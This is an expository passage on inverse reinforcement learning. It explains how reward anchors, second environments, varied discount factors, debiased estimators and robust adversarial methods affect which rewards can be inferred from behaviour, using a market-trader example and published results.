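For the trader, the anchors are packing up in s1 (reward −1) and staying at home at the start (reward 0). She packs up 11.9% of the time, so V(s1) = −1 − log 0.119 = 1.127. Trading on is then worth log 0.881 + 1.127 = 1. At the start, opening is worth 0.514 more than staying at home, and subtracting the discounted value of s1, 0.9 × 1.127, leaves a reward of −0.5. All the recovered rewards are correct.

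Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that any other set of assumptions that singles out one reward is equivalent to fixing the rewards of an anchor. Some of these assumptions can be checked. For example, a learner might assume that rewards depend only on the state and not on the action. Both actions in s1 end the episode, so the trader would then choose each one half of the time. She chooses one of them 88% of the time, which rules out the assumption.

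Analysts often set the anchor's reward to 0 because they have no better value. Kalouptsidi and colleagues say that data on what firms pay to enter a market, or recover when they leave it, are extremely rare. Prices for new and scrapped ships do exist, but both vary dramatically with the state of the market, so no single number would be adequate.

### A wrong anchor

Suppose the learner assumes a reward of 0 for packing up, when the true reward is −1. Its value for s1 is then 2.127, which is too high by 1. It infers a reward of 2 for trading on, and −1.4 for opening instead of −0.5. The error of 0.9 in the reward for opening cancels the discounted error in the value of s1, and the learner reproduces the trader's behaviour exactly.

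If the town refuses half of all permits, the two mistakes no longer cancel. The learner estimates the value of opening as −1.4 + 0.45 × 2.127 = −0.443, but the true value is 0.007. It therefore predicts that she will open 39% of the time, when she will actually open 50% of the time.

A wrong anchor has the same effect as potential shaping under the original transition probabilities, so the STARC distance in the original environment is 0 and no observation there can reveal the mistake. If the anchor is wrong by the same amount in every state and the process never ends, the mistake only adds a constant to every reward, so it does no harm in other environments either.

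### Predictions that survive a wrong anchor

Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out which predictions depend on the anchor. The table applies their results to the trader.

| Change | True share who open | Prediction with the wrong anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 63% |
| A subsidy of 0.2 for opening | 67% | 67% |
| Packing up is no longer allowed | 60% | 60% |
| All rewards double | 69% | 69% |
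| The cost of opening halves | 68% | 77% |
| The town refuses half of all permits | 50% | 39% |

A learner can safely predict how an agent will respond when a known amount is added to a reward, because the observed behavior already determines the differences in value that drive the agent's choices, and the addition changes them by a known amount. Removing an action is also safe if the remaining actions still lead where they did before. Halving a cost is not safe, because the learner has to know how large the cost was. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that, among linear changes to the rewards, only known additions and changes to the overall scale or level are safe for every possible set of transition probabilities.

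A learner can predict behaviour correctly but welfare incorrectly. When all the rewards double, the value of s1 rises by 0.89, but the learner with the wrong anchor predicts a rise of 1.89. Adding known amounts to the rewards doesn't cause errors in either prediction.

A wrong anchor can reverse a prediction. Suppose that opening costs 1 and that packing up earns 2, because the trader can sell the stall. A learner that assumes packing up earns nothing infers a reward of +0.8 for opening. If a subsidy then halves the cost of opening, the learner halves this inferred reward and predicts fewer stalls, although the subsidy would lead to more.

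Something similar happened with Paul Scott's model of American farmland, which set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used the resale price of farmland as a direct measure of V, and the data rejected the assumption that these costs were zero. The models with and without that assumption predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions when replanting became more expensive, as it would under a fertiliser tax. The test relies on further assumptions about how land markets set prices.

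Restricting the form of the reward makes more predictions safe, provided the assumed form is right. For instance, if profits depend in a known way on demand, an analyst can predict how firms would respond to more volatile demand without knowing their fixed costs.

### Observing a second environment

A second environment can replace the assumption about the anchor. Suppose the learner observes the trader both before and after the town starts refusing permits. The log-odds of opening fall from 0.514 to 0.007, a drop of 0.507. Since s1 contributes 0.9 × V(s1) before the change and 0.45 × V(s1) after it, V(s1) must be 0.507/0.45 = 1.127. The reward for packing up then follows from how often she does it.

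Cao and colleagues prove a general version. The learner looks for values V₁ and V₂, one set for each environment, that yield the same reward in both. With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations in 2n unknowns. The environments are different enough if no adjustments to V₁ and V₂, apart from constant ones, change the two rewards in the same way. In that case, either no reward fits both environments or the reward is unique up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. The method fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce identical shaped rewards.

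A pair of environments can pass this test and still be nearly useless in practice. If the town refuses only 1% of permits, the trader's log-odds fall by 0.010, and an error of 0.01 in measuring that fall changes the estimate of V(s1) by 1.1. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how much the equations amplify small errors.

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. If the reward stays the same as the demonstrator runs out of time, her policy changes, and those changes help separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues prove that her changing policy determines the reward up to a constant if she can reach every state, her actions lead to sufficiently varied paths, and the learner knows the reward at the end.

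### Demonstrators with different planning horizons

Observing two people who share a reward but discount the future differently also provides the missing information. Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. Their algorithm matched the behaviour but not the reward when given only the policy for γ = 0.95. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, it recovered the reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, with errors about ten times smaller. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Rolland and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions for identifying the reward from two or three experts, including the case where only the discount factor differs.

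These results require the learner to have the correct γ for each person. Suppose a second trader has the same rewards as the first but γ = 0.5, so she opens a stall 52% of the time. If the learner assumes her γ is 0.7, it halves the gap between the two traders' discount factors, and its estimate of V(s1) is twice the true value. It then estimates the reward for packing up as 0.13, when the true reward is −1. The wrong reward still fits both traders' behavior exactly. Observing more traders wouldn't expose the error in so small a problem, because each one adds only one new observation and another unknown γ.

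More demonstrators can help in larger problems. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that with wrong discount factors, there may be no reward that fits, or only one, which is wrong. Each additional expert adds one equation per state and action but only one unknown value per state, so it should become rarer for any reward to fit the wrong discount factors.

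They checked this by trying discount factors in steps of 0.01 on three small tasks. In one task, the experts chose between a safer reward and a larger but riskier one. With two experts, every pair of discount factors gave a unique reward that fitted perfectly, and about 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, and the same was true in the other two tasks.

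That search used the experts' exact policies. The practical algorithm that Yao and colleagues built for soft-optimal experts matches behaviour only approximately, so it accepts more rewards as fitting. Its average error on new tasks was 0.21 in the first task, compared with 0.04 and 0 in the others. A second algorithm, for experts who never make mistakes, ranked the discount factors correctly but did not recover their exact values.

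Choosing the rewards and discount factors with the highest likelihood can fail because the usual formula discounts later observations by γ. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a smaller γ can improve the score just by giving those observations less weight.

### When the reward is known and beliefs are not

An observer who knows the reward can use the same equations to infer from behaviour what the demonstrator believes about the environment, as in the practice tasks that Reddy and colleagues used. Professional tennis is a high-stakes case with real people. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a server wants to win the service game, and sets the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

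The server aims each serve to the receiver's left, right or body. If both players were in equilibrium and the server mixed all three, each direction would give the same chance of winning the game. Otherwise, the server could gain by using the best one more often. Anderson and colleagues reject the hypothesis of equal chances for most of the elite players they studied. They calculate that the best sequence of directions would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. Djokovic's chance against Nadal would rise from 83% to 93.7%, though a table in the paper puts his observed rate at 75%. Both calculations assume that the receiver doesn't adapt.

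To find out why players serve badly, Anderson and colleagues estimated what a server would have to believe for his choices to make sense. These beliefs concern the chance that a serve in each direction lands in, and the chance of winning the rally if it does. In the model that usually fitted best, the server plans only to the end of the current point. In that model, his choices were nearly optimal given his beliefs, but the beliefs differed from the actual probabilities. Most of the loss came from these false beliefs rather than from poor planning.

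The inferred beliefs still depend on the decision model. When Anderson and colleagues assumed that the server plans for the whole game, the same choices implied beliefs that were too pessimistic, and the data nearly always rejected that model. The inferred beliefs also depend on the reward. If a player avoided some serves to protect a sore shoulder, someone using this method would conclude that he underrated them.

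### Choosing which environments to observe

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proposed letting the learner set up the environments itself rather than wait for useful variation. They proved that a learner free to choose any environment can find a reward on d states to within ε after observing a number of environments that grows only as log(d/ε).

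In practice, a laboratory may have a fixed list of environments and have to pay for every demonstration. Victor Villin and colleagues address this case in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for soft-optimal experts whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They measure how much an environment can reveal about the reward by how strongly the expert's policy there would respond to small changes in each combination of weights. The policy does not respond to changes in a combination that amounts to potential shaping.

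The method has two phases. It first goes through the available environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. From then on, it repeats three steps:

1. Add up the information gathered so far about each combination of weights.
2. For each environment, find the combination for which a new demonstration would add the most relative to that total.
3. Observe the expert in the environment with the largest such ratio, and update the reward.

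For example, suppose the learner has 10 units of information about one weight and 1 unit about another. It would choose an environment that offers 0.5 more units about the second weight over one that offers 2 more about the first, because the ratio of new to existing information is 0.5 for the second weight and 0.2 for the first.

Villin and colleagues judge the inferred reward by the policy it leads to. They prove that, after n rounds, the loss in the worst of the available environments is at most proportional to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent combinations of weights the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. The guarantee requires the first phase to use no more than half of the rounds. Any other environment may add a further loss that no number of demonstrations removes, because it can depend on combinations of weights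 that none of the available environments reveal.

They tested the method on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available environments. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives this loss multiplied by 100. In the first set, the ten environments differed from each other about equally. In the second, some were close to each other and others were isolated.

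| How the learner used its 100 demonstrations | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

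In the evenly varied set, nearly all of the improvement came from using several environments rather than from choosing among them. In the unevenly varied set, actively choosing environments cut the loss by about a third compared with taking each in turn. With only one environment, inferring a reward did worse than copying the policy.

The largest saving in demonstrations came in a test with 100 random mazes. When the learner chose mazes actively from the start, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The guarantee doesn't cover this version, which skips the first phase. The two-phase version caught up with it after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares she could reach were equally good.

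### When the decision model is wrong in every environment

The simulated experts in these tests were exactly soft-optimal, and the learner knew their inverse temperature. A wrong inverse temperature leaves a loss that more demonstrations don't remove. Varying the environment removes ambiguity about the reward, but it doesn't correct the decision model. If that model is wrong in every environment, the learner may find a single reward that fits all the environments it has seen but is still false.

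In the earlier example, the demonstrator chooses between action A, which gives 1 and ends the episode, and action B, which gives 2 and leads to four worthless actions. Here γ = α = β = 1, the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, and the learner assumes the MCE model. B always leads to the four actions in one environment, but only half of the time in another, where it otherwise ends the episode. The four actions add no value for the demonstrator, so she takes B 73% of the time in both environments.

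With the reward for A set at 1, the learner infers that the state after B is worth 0, because reaching it half as often doesn't change the demonstrator's choices. It correctly infers a reward of 2 for B. But under the MCE model, four equally popular actions have a combined value of 0 only if each has a reward of −ln 4 ≈ −1.386. The learner therefore infers that the demonstrator dislikes all four, when she doesn't mind them. In a third environment, where B leads to just one of these actions, it predicts that she will take B 40% of the time, but she still takes it 73% of the time.

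If the learner had also observed the third environment, no reward would have fitted all three, which would have shown that some assumption was wrong. It would not have shown which one, since a wrong γ or a false belief about the transition probabilities can also leave no reward that fits. Because they can expose an error in this way, environments that differ in how many options they offer are a good test of the MCE model. Nothing in the active method favours them, because it calculates the information in each environment on the assumption that the MCE model is correct.

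## Removing estimation bias under the soft-optimal model

A learner can assume the right decision model and still infer the wrong reward, because it estimates the reward from recorded behavior using an imperfect procedure. Economists and statisticians have developed several corrections for such procedures, all of which assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal. If she isn't, a better estimator still leads the learner toward a wrong reward.

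The anchor calculation for the market trader relied on her exact choice probabilities and the exact transition probabilities. A learner facing a large problem has neither, only a list of steps, each giving a state, an action and the next state.

### Why squared errors favour flat values

Choices reveal the differences between the action values in a state but not their overall level. The anchor action a₀, whose reward the learner knows, fixes the level through the soft Bellman equation:

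Q(s,a₀) = R(s,a₀) + γE[V(s')]

The gap between the two sides is the Bellman error, and a natural plan is to choose the Q that makes its square as small as possible. But the learner can't compute the average over next states. The obvious shortcut is to use the one next state in the record, which gives the temporal-difference (TD) error:

R(s,a₀) + γV(s') − Q(s,a₀)

On average the TD error equals the Bellman error. Its square does not behave so well, as Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows:

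E[ (TD error)² ] = (Bellman error)² + γ² Var(V(s'))

Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal chance, the anchor's reward is 0 and γ = 0.9. The correct Q is 4.5, which gives a Bellman error of 0. But the TD error is 4.5 after a good outcome and −4.5 after a bad one, so its square is 20.25 either way, which is 0.81 times the variance of 25. A value function that puts both next states at 5 has a TD error of 0, so the squared TD error favours values that are too flat.

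Other observations reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. Suppose the record contains 1,000 anchor choices in the first state and 500 in each of the two next states, where the anchor ends the episode and so reveals the true values of 0 and 10. The learner that minimises the total squared TD error estimates these values as 2.2 and 7.8. It therefore overstates the reward of any first-state action that leads straight to the better next state by 2.0, and understates the reward of any that leads straight to the worse one by the same amount. More data in the same proportions would not reduce these errors, even though the decision model is correct.

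Two independent draws of the next state would remove the bias, because the product of their TD errors equals the squared Bellman error in expectation. Recorded demonstrations contain only one draw for each action taken, and in a large environment the demonstrator may never return to the same state.

### Subtracting the variance

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, remove the extra term without estimating transition probabilities. They use the fact that a variance is the smallest mean squared error that any single guess z can achieve:

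Var(V(s')) = min_z E[ (V(s') − z)² ]

Subtracting a minimum is the same as maximising the negative, so

(Bellman error)² = max_z E[ (TD error)² − γ²(V(s') − z)² ]

In the example, z = 5 gives 20.25 − 20.25 = 0, the right answer, and z = 4 gives −0.81. The best guess differs for each state and action, so Kang and colleagues replace z with a function ζ(s,a), usually a neural network. The learner then solves

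min_Q max_ζ E[ −log π_Q(a|s) + 1{a = a₀} ( (TD error)² − γ²(V_Q(s') − ζ(s,a))² ) ]

Here π_Q is the soft-optimal policy for Q, and 1{a = a₀} is 1 for the anchor action and 0 otherwise. The first term fits the choices. The rest applies only at the anchor action, because the reward for other actions is unknown and could be chosen to offset any error.

Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between two steps:

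1. Hold Q fixed and train ζ to predict the value of the next state, for every action in the record.
2. Hold ζ fixed and adjust Q to lower the loss.

Finally, the method computes each reward as R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a), so ζ has to cover all the actions, not just the anchor. In a deterministic environment, the variance is 0 and the first step is not needed to find Q.

This loss isn't convex, but Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it slopes wherever it is above its minimum, and more steeply the higher it is. Gradient descent therefore has no false minima to get stuck in. The conditions hold for linear functions with enough independent features and, under further assumptions, for very wide neural networks. If the class of functions contains the true Q, the error in Q shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N observations.

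They tested GLADIUS on simulated data from John Rust's standard bus engine problem. Each period, a manager decides whether to maintain a bus engine, at a cost that rises with mileage, or replace it for a fixed cost of 5. The table gives the average percentage error in the inferred rewards when each bus is simulated for 100 periods.

| Method | 50 buses | 1,000 buses | 5,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
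| Rust's nested fixed point | 3.62 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | 3.62 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| GLADIUS | 3.44 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| SAmQ, which groups similar states | 4.92 | 1.55 | ran out of memory |
| IQ-Learn | 114 | 113 | 119 |
| Copying the policy | 81 | 72 | 46 |

The first two methods had the true transition probabilities and the true form of the reward, so it's surprising that GLADIUS beat them. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the average, which weights states by how often the manager visits them. Most visits were at mileages of 1 to 5. At a mileage of 10, which the tabulated sample never reached, GLADIUS estimated the maintenance cost as 9.4 instead of 10, while the other two methods came within 0.13 of the true value. When Kang and colleagues added 100 irrelevant variables to the state, GLADIUS had an error of 11%, against 321% for IQ-Learn. Their networks had only two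 hidden layers of ten units each, so the guarantee for very wide networks may not apply to these results.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the variance correction. IQ-Learn and policy copying do badly because they don't use the anchor to fix the level of the values, which is a problem of ambiguity. The bus problem may also be unable to test the correction, because Kang names engine replacement as the usual anchor. Replacement always resets the mileage to 1, so the next state is certain and the correction to the Bellman error is 0. A better test would use an anchor whose next state is random and run GLADIUS with and without ζ.

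A small Bellman error doesn't guarantee accurate values either. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant C to every value produces a Bellman error of only (1 − γ)C. A constant shift is harmless, but errors that vary between states can distort the inferred rewards. Suppose the anchor action is staying in the current town, and the learner values one town 10 too high and another 10 too low. With γ = 0.95, the Bellman error at the anchor has a magnitude of only 0.5 in each town, yet the inferred reward for moving from the first town to the second is 19.5 too high.

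### How a policy error reaches the reward

Many methods first estimate the demonstrator's policy, then compute the reward from it. An error in the policy estimate carries over to the reward.

In state s1, the trader packs up 11.9% of the time, for a reward of −1, and otherwise keeps trading. Flexible estimators tend to pull rare frequencies towards the average, so suppose the learner estimates 15%. The anchor formula then puts the value of s1 at −1 − log 0.15 = 0.897 instead of the true 1.127, and the inferred reward for opening a stall is −0.29 instead of −0.5. Halving the error in the policy would only roughly halve the error in the reward.

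An orthogonal estimator removes this proportional effect, so that a small first-stage error has a much smaller effect on the result. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira's nested pseudo-likelihood method, published in 2002, has this property in single-agent problems. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the policy from the record.
2. For a trial reward, compute what following that policy would be worth from each state, then find the choice probabilities of someone who responds to those values.
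3. Choose the reward under which these probabilities best explain the recorded choices.
4. Replace the policy estimate with the new probabilities and repeat if necessary.

Under the trader's true rewards, a policy of packing up 15% of the time has a value of 1.123 in s1, including the entropy bonus. That is only 0.004 below the correct value, so the inferred reward for opening would also be off by about 0.004. The error is small because a soft-optimal policy maximises this value, and a smooth function is nearly flat around its maximum. If the demonstrator isn't soft-optimal, her policy doesn't maximise the value, and the error may not be small.

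Nested pseudo-likelihood normally assumes that a few parameters describe the reward. Later orthogonal estimators by Victor Chernozhukov, Vira Semenova and others allow machine learning in the first stage but make the same assumption about the reward.

### Debiased estimates without a reward formula

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) lets the reward be any bounded function and estimates quantities that depend on it, such as the value of one policy relative to another.

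The learner doesn't need an anchor for some of these quantities. Potential shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the log-policy reward gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as long as γ and the transition probabilities stay the same. Under the trader's true rewards, opening a stall and trading on is worth −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 more than staying at home. Under the log-policy reward, the two plans are worth −0.58 and −0.98, so the difference is again 0.4.

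The learner still has to estimate the policy, and smoothing biases its logarithm. The remedy is to add a correction computed from fresh data. If p̂ is the estimated probability of packing up and p̄ is the frequency in the fresh data, the corrected estimate of the log-probability is

log p̂ + (p̄ − p̂)/p̂

With p̂ = 0.15 and p̄ = 0.119, this gives −2.10, compared with −1.90 before the correction and a true value of −2.13. The error in the value of s1 falls from 0.23 to 0.02. In a problem this small the learner could use p̄ directly, but when there are too many states to count frequencies in each, it needs a smoothed estimate and a correction averaged over the whole record.

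To estimate the value of a policy π, van der Laan and colleagues add three averages:

- the estimated value V̂(s) of the starting states
- ρ(s) × (π(a|s)/π̂(a|s)) × (log π̂(a|s) + γV̂(s') − Q̂(s,a)) over all recorded steps
- ρ(s) × (π(a|s)/π̂(a|s) − 1) over all recorded steps

Here π̂ is the estimated policy of the demonstrator, V̂ and Q̂ are estimated values of following π, and ρ(s) is how often π would visit state s, with later visits discounted, divided by how often s appears in the record. The second average corrects the value estimates using TD errors that are not squared, so randomness in the next state averages out. The third average corrects the log-policy, and for a policy that always packs up, it reduces to the trader's correction.

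The procedure fits the estimates on four fifths of the trajectories and computes the corrections on the remaining fifth. It repeats this for each fifth, so the corrections always use data that the estimates were not fit on. The leftover error depends on squares and products of the first-stage errors, so an error of 0.1 in each of two estimates leaves an error of roughly 0.01. The confidence intervals are valid only if the error in the estimated policy shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of trajectories.

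They tested the method in simulations with two continuous state variables and four actions, repeating each simulation 300 times. They estimated the value of a fixed policy and the value of the policy that a soft-optimal agent would adopt if the problem changed.

| Target | Trajectories | Bias before correction | Bias after correction | Share of 95% intervals containing the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
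| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 91.3% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| New soft-optimal policy | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90.0% |
| New soft-optimal policy | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 91.3% |
| New soft-optimal policy | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94.3% |

With 10,000 trajectories, the correction removed 83% of the bias for the fixed policy and 86% for the new one. With 2,500, it removed only about a fifth for the fixed policy, and the typical total error barely changed. Coverage of 90.0% and 91.3% over 300 repetitions is clearly below 95%, so the intervals were somewhat too narrow in the smaller samples. Ordinary 95% intervals around the uncorrected estimates would do far worse, containing the target only about 60% of the time for the fixed policy and 40% for the new one, given the bias and spread that van der Laan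 and colleagues report at 10,000 trajectories.

The same bias can arise when a learner carries a reward from one environment to another. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that infers a reward on, say, a test track and uses it to plan on city streets. If the learner fixes the estimated reward before planning, errors from the first task pass directly into the second. Their method solves the Bellman equations for both environments together, which cancels the direct effect of errors in solving the first. The two approaches give the same answer with unlimited data, so the method helps only in finite samples. The method also requires the track data to cover the situations that the new policy will meet.

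### A precise estimate with two readings

Van der Laan and colleagues also applied their method to real people, in one case using 731 episodes of acute illness reconstructed from a 1987 American survey. Each day, an employed person chose whether to work and whether to see a doctor. They estimated what would happen if nobody could see a doctor in the first three days. With γ = 0.9, discounted visits would fall by 0.225 per episode, and the value of people's behaviour would rise by 0.383, with a 95% interval from 0.310 to 0.455.

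People appear to gain from losing an option because this measure of value counts the reward but leaves out the entropy bonus, or equivalently the hidden tastes that lead people to choose a doctor on a particular day. With α = 1, the tea drinker who values tea at 1 and coffee at 0 has tea on 73% of mornings, so her average reward is 0.73. Without coffee, it would be 1. But if the value includes the entropy bonus, losing coffee lowers it from 1.31 to 1.

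She gains 0.27 from losing the option if her coffees were mistakes, but loses 0.31 if she wanted them. The illness result can be read in the same two ways. Its interval excludes 0 by a wide margin, but we can't tell from it whether the restriction would make patients better off.

### Choosing one reward by least squares

For users who need a single reward function and have no anchor, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* selects one of the rewards that fit, using a least-squares criterion that weights states and actions by how often the demonstrator visits them. The paper calls the result a canonical representative and says that the choice doesn't remove the ambiguity.

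The method first estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then computes the least-squares reward from it. The paper bounds how much policy error affects that reward, both for independent samples and for data from one long sequence of dependent choices. When the transition probabilities are unknown, a second algorithm approximates them with a limited set of functions, which adds approximation error.

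These bounds apply to the distance from the selected reward, which may not be the demonstrator's. Suppose a rule selects the fitting reward with the smallest mean square over the trader's choices. It would set the reward for opening at 0.05, when her true reward is −0.5, and the reward for trading on at 0.29, when her true reward is 1. The selected reward reproduces her behaviour exactly. But if the town then refused half of all permits, this reward would predict that she opens 58% of the time, when she would actually open 50% of the time. The log-policy reward predicts 63%, so the least-squares reward is more accurate here, but only by chance.

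### When the record contains luck

Maximum likelihood and min-max inference are two standard ways of fitting a soft-optimal model, and even the choice between them matters when outcomes are random. Min-max inference chooses the reward function that minimizes the gap between the demonstrator's recorded total reward and the best achievable total of reward plus entropy bonus. For rewards linear in features, this amounts to matching feature totals.

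*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the exact relation between the two. For any reward and any recorded trajectory without discounting,

min-max loss + Σ_t ( V(s_t+1) − E[V(s_t+1)] ) = −α Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t)

The right-hand side is α times the loss that maximum likelihood minimises. The sum on the left is the correction term, which measures how much better each state, including the starting state, turned out than the demonstrator could have expected. These differences average to 0 with unlimited data, so the two methods then agree. They also agree on any record if the starting state and the dynamics are deterministic.

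Maximum likelihood and min-max inference can disagree badly on a limited record. Suppose a gambler can take 0 for certain or toss a fair coin to win 4 or lose 2. She values each unit of money at θ = 1 and α = 1, so the bet is worth 1 to her and she takes it 73 times in 100. She is slightly lucky, winning 40 of those bets and losing 33. Maximum likelihood estimates θ from her choices and gives 1. Min-max inference estimates θ by finding a policy whose expected winnings match her average of 0.94 per round. Since each bet yields 1 on average, that policy must bet 94% of the time, which requires θ to be 2.75. Had she won 34 bets and lost 39, the min-max estimate would have been 0.32.

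Min-max inference has a convex loss, which makes it easier to optimize. *Fast Rates* shows that the correction term can make the likelihood nonconvex when dynamics are random, so a learner using maximum likelihood might settle on a reward that isn't the best fit. For min-max inference with linear rewards, the paper proves that the squared error in the reward weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n trajectories, if errors count more in directions that affect behaviour more.

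### What a confidence interval covers when the model is wrong

The guarantee in *Fast Rates* still holds when no reward in the class makes a soft-optimal agent behave like the demonstrator, but the target is then the reward whose predicted behaviour is closest to the demonstrator's in KL divergence. A 95% confidence interval built around such an estimate contains this best-fitting reward about 95% of the time, but may almost never contain the true one.

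In the earlier example with four worthless follow-ups, an MCE learner with their values fixed at 0 infers that B is worth 0.386 less than A, although B is actually worth 1 more. After 100 choices, its 95% interval for B's value minus A's runs from about −0.83 to 0.06. After 1,000 choices, the interval runs from −0.53 to −0.25, so the learner infers with high confidence that the demonstrator prefers A.

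The best-fitting reward can also depend on when the observer watches. Suppose tea is always worth 1 more than coffee to a man, but he chooses with β = 2 in the morning and β = 0.5 in the evening. A learner that assumes β = 1 and a constant reward gap between the drinks matches how often he chooses tea overall. If 90% of the record comes from mornings, the best-fitting gap is 1.77. If 90% comes from evenings, it is 0.61. Two research teams could study the same man and report narrow intervals that don't overlap, even though each interval contains the best-fitting gap for that team's mix of mornings and evenings.

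Van der Laan and colleagues can compute a log-policy reward from any policy that gives every action a positive probability, whether or not the person is soft-optimal. Their intervals can therefore be valid for quantities calculated from that reward even if those quantities are unrelated to the person's preferences.

Removing estimation bias can increase the total error. Suppose the tea drinker's true gap is 0.5 and her β is 2, but the learner assumes β = 1. From a smoothed estimate that she has tea on 65% of mornings, the learner infers a gap of 0.62. From a debiased estimate, which restores the correct frequency of 73%, it infers a gap of 1, twice the true value.

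The illness data show how much an assumption can change estimates of real people's rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues treat γ as known, repeat the analysis for several values, and set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to 0. On the first day of illness, the estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor is 0.18 at γ = 0.90, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.43. At γ = 0.99 the estimate is 0.86, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.37. Each estimate lies outside the other's interval because the intervals don't account for uncertainty about γ.

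## Inference that guards against an inaccurate model

Designers may know that a learner's model is probably wrong without knowing how. They can't add the missing bias to the model, so they have to limit the effect of the error. Methods for doing this can improve task performance, meaning the true reward that the learner's policy earns, or make the inferred reward more accurate. Better task performance doesn't imply a more accurate inferred reward, and most published tests measure only task performance.

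### An opponent who interferes

A self-driving car might learn from recordings of a car that handles differently. Viano, Huang and colleagues study this mismatch in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2021), for a learner that assumes the MCE model. The learner knows how often the demonstrator visits each state and knows its own transition probabilities, but not the demonstrator's. Rewards depend only on the state, because the action that reaches a goal in one car may not reach it in another.

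They compare the learned policy with the one the learner would have found if the demonstrator had acted in its own environment. The mismatch costs at most

γ R_max D / (1 − γ)²

in true reward. R_max is the size of the largest reward. D is the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the two sets of transition probabilities. The bound applies if some policy in the learner's environment can reproduce the demonstrator's state visits. It limits the loss in task performance, so it doesn't conflict with the theorem that wrong transition probabilities can leave the inferred reward far from the truth.

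In their main example, the demonstrator makes a single choice. Her first action usually leads to a good state, with a reward of 1 on every later step, but she can slip into a bad state, with a reward of −1 on every later step. Her second action always leads to the bad state. Suppose she slips 10% of the time, the learner's environment has no slips, and γ = 0.9. She always takes the first action. The learner sees her in the bad state 10% of the time and concludes that she sometimes chose to go there. It therefore takes the second action 10% of the time and earns 7.2 instead of the possible 9.

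D is 0.2 in this example, so Viano and colleagues' bound is 18. That is ten times the actual loss of 1.8, and as large as the gap between the best and worst policies. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, and the loss in this example is proportional to D.

Their robust algorithm gives the learner an opponent who takes control on a fraction p of the steps:

1. For a trial reward, find the learner's best policy against an opponent who always picks the worst available action.
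2. Compare the states that the two of them visit together with the states the demonstrator visited.
3. Adjust the reward to reduce the difference, and repeat.

The learner then acts alone, using its half of the solution. In the example, the opponent causes some of the visits to the bad state, so the learner needs to cause fewer itself. Viano and colleagues give a formula for this case. With p = 5%, the learner takes the first action 94.7% of the time and earns 8.05. With p = 10%, it always takes the first action and earns the full 9. With p = 20%, no policy can match the record, because the opponent alone causes too many visits to the bad state.

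The opponent improves the learner's policy here, but the reward inferred without it was already good enough. A standard learner that takes the first action 90% of the time has correctly inferred that the good state is better. If it had planned optimally for that reward instead of reproducing the demonstrator's action frequencies, it would have earned 9 without any opponent.

The record would also look the same if the demonstrator never slipped and deliberately chose the bad state one time in ten. A learner with a 10% opponent would then mistake her choices for accidents.

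Viano and colleagues tested the algorithm in five gridworlds, one of which had a more complex reward. Random jumps replaced between 0 and 20% of the demonstrator's moves, and 0, 5 or 10% of the learner's. As the demonstrator's environment became noisier than the learner's, the standard method earned steadily less true reward, while the robust method's reward stayed much closer to the best possible.

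In one gridworld, the squares had rewards of 0, −1 or −100 and the learner's noise was 5%. Performance stayed steady until the demonstrator's noise passed 10% with a 5% opponent, or 15% with a 10% opponent. This agrees with the theory, in which an opponent of strength p protects against values of D up to 2p.

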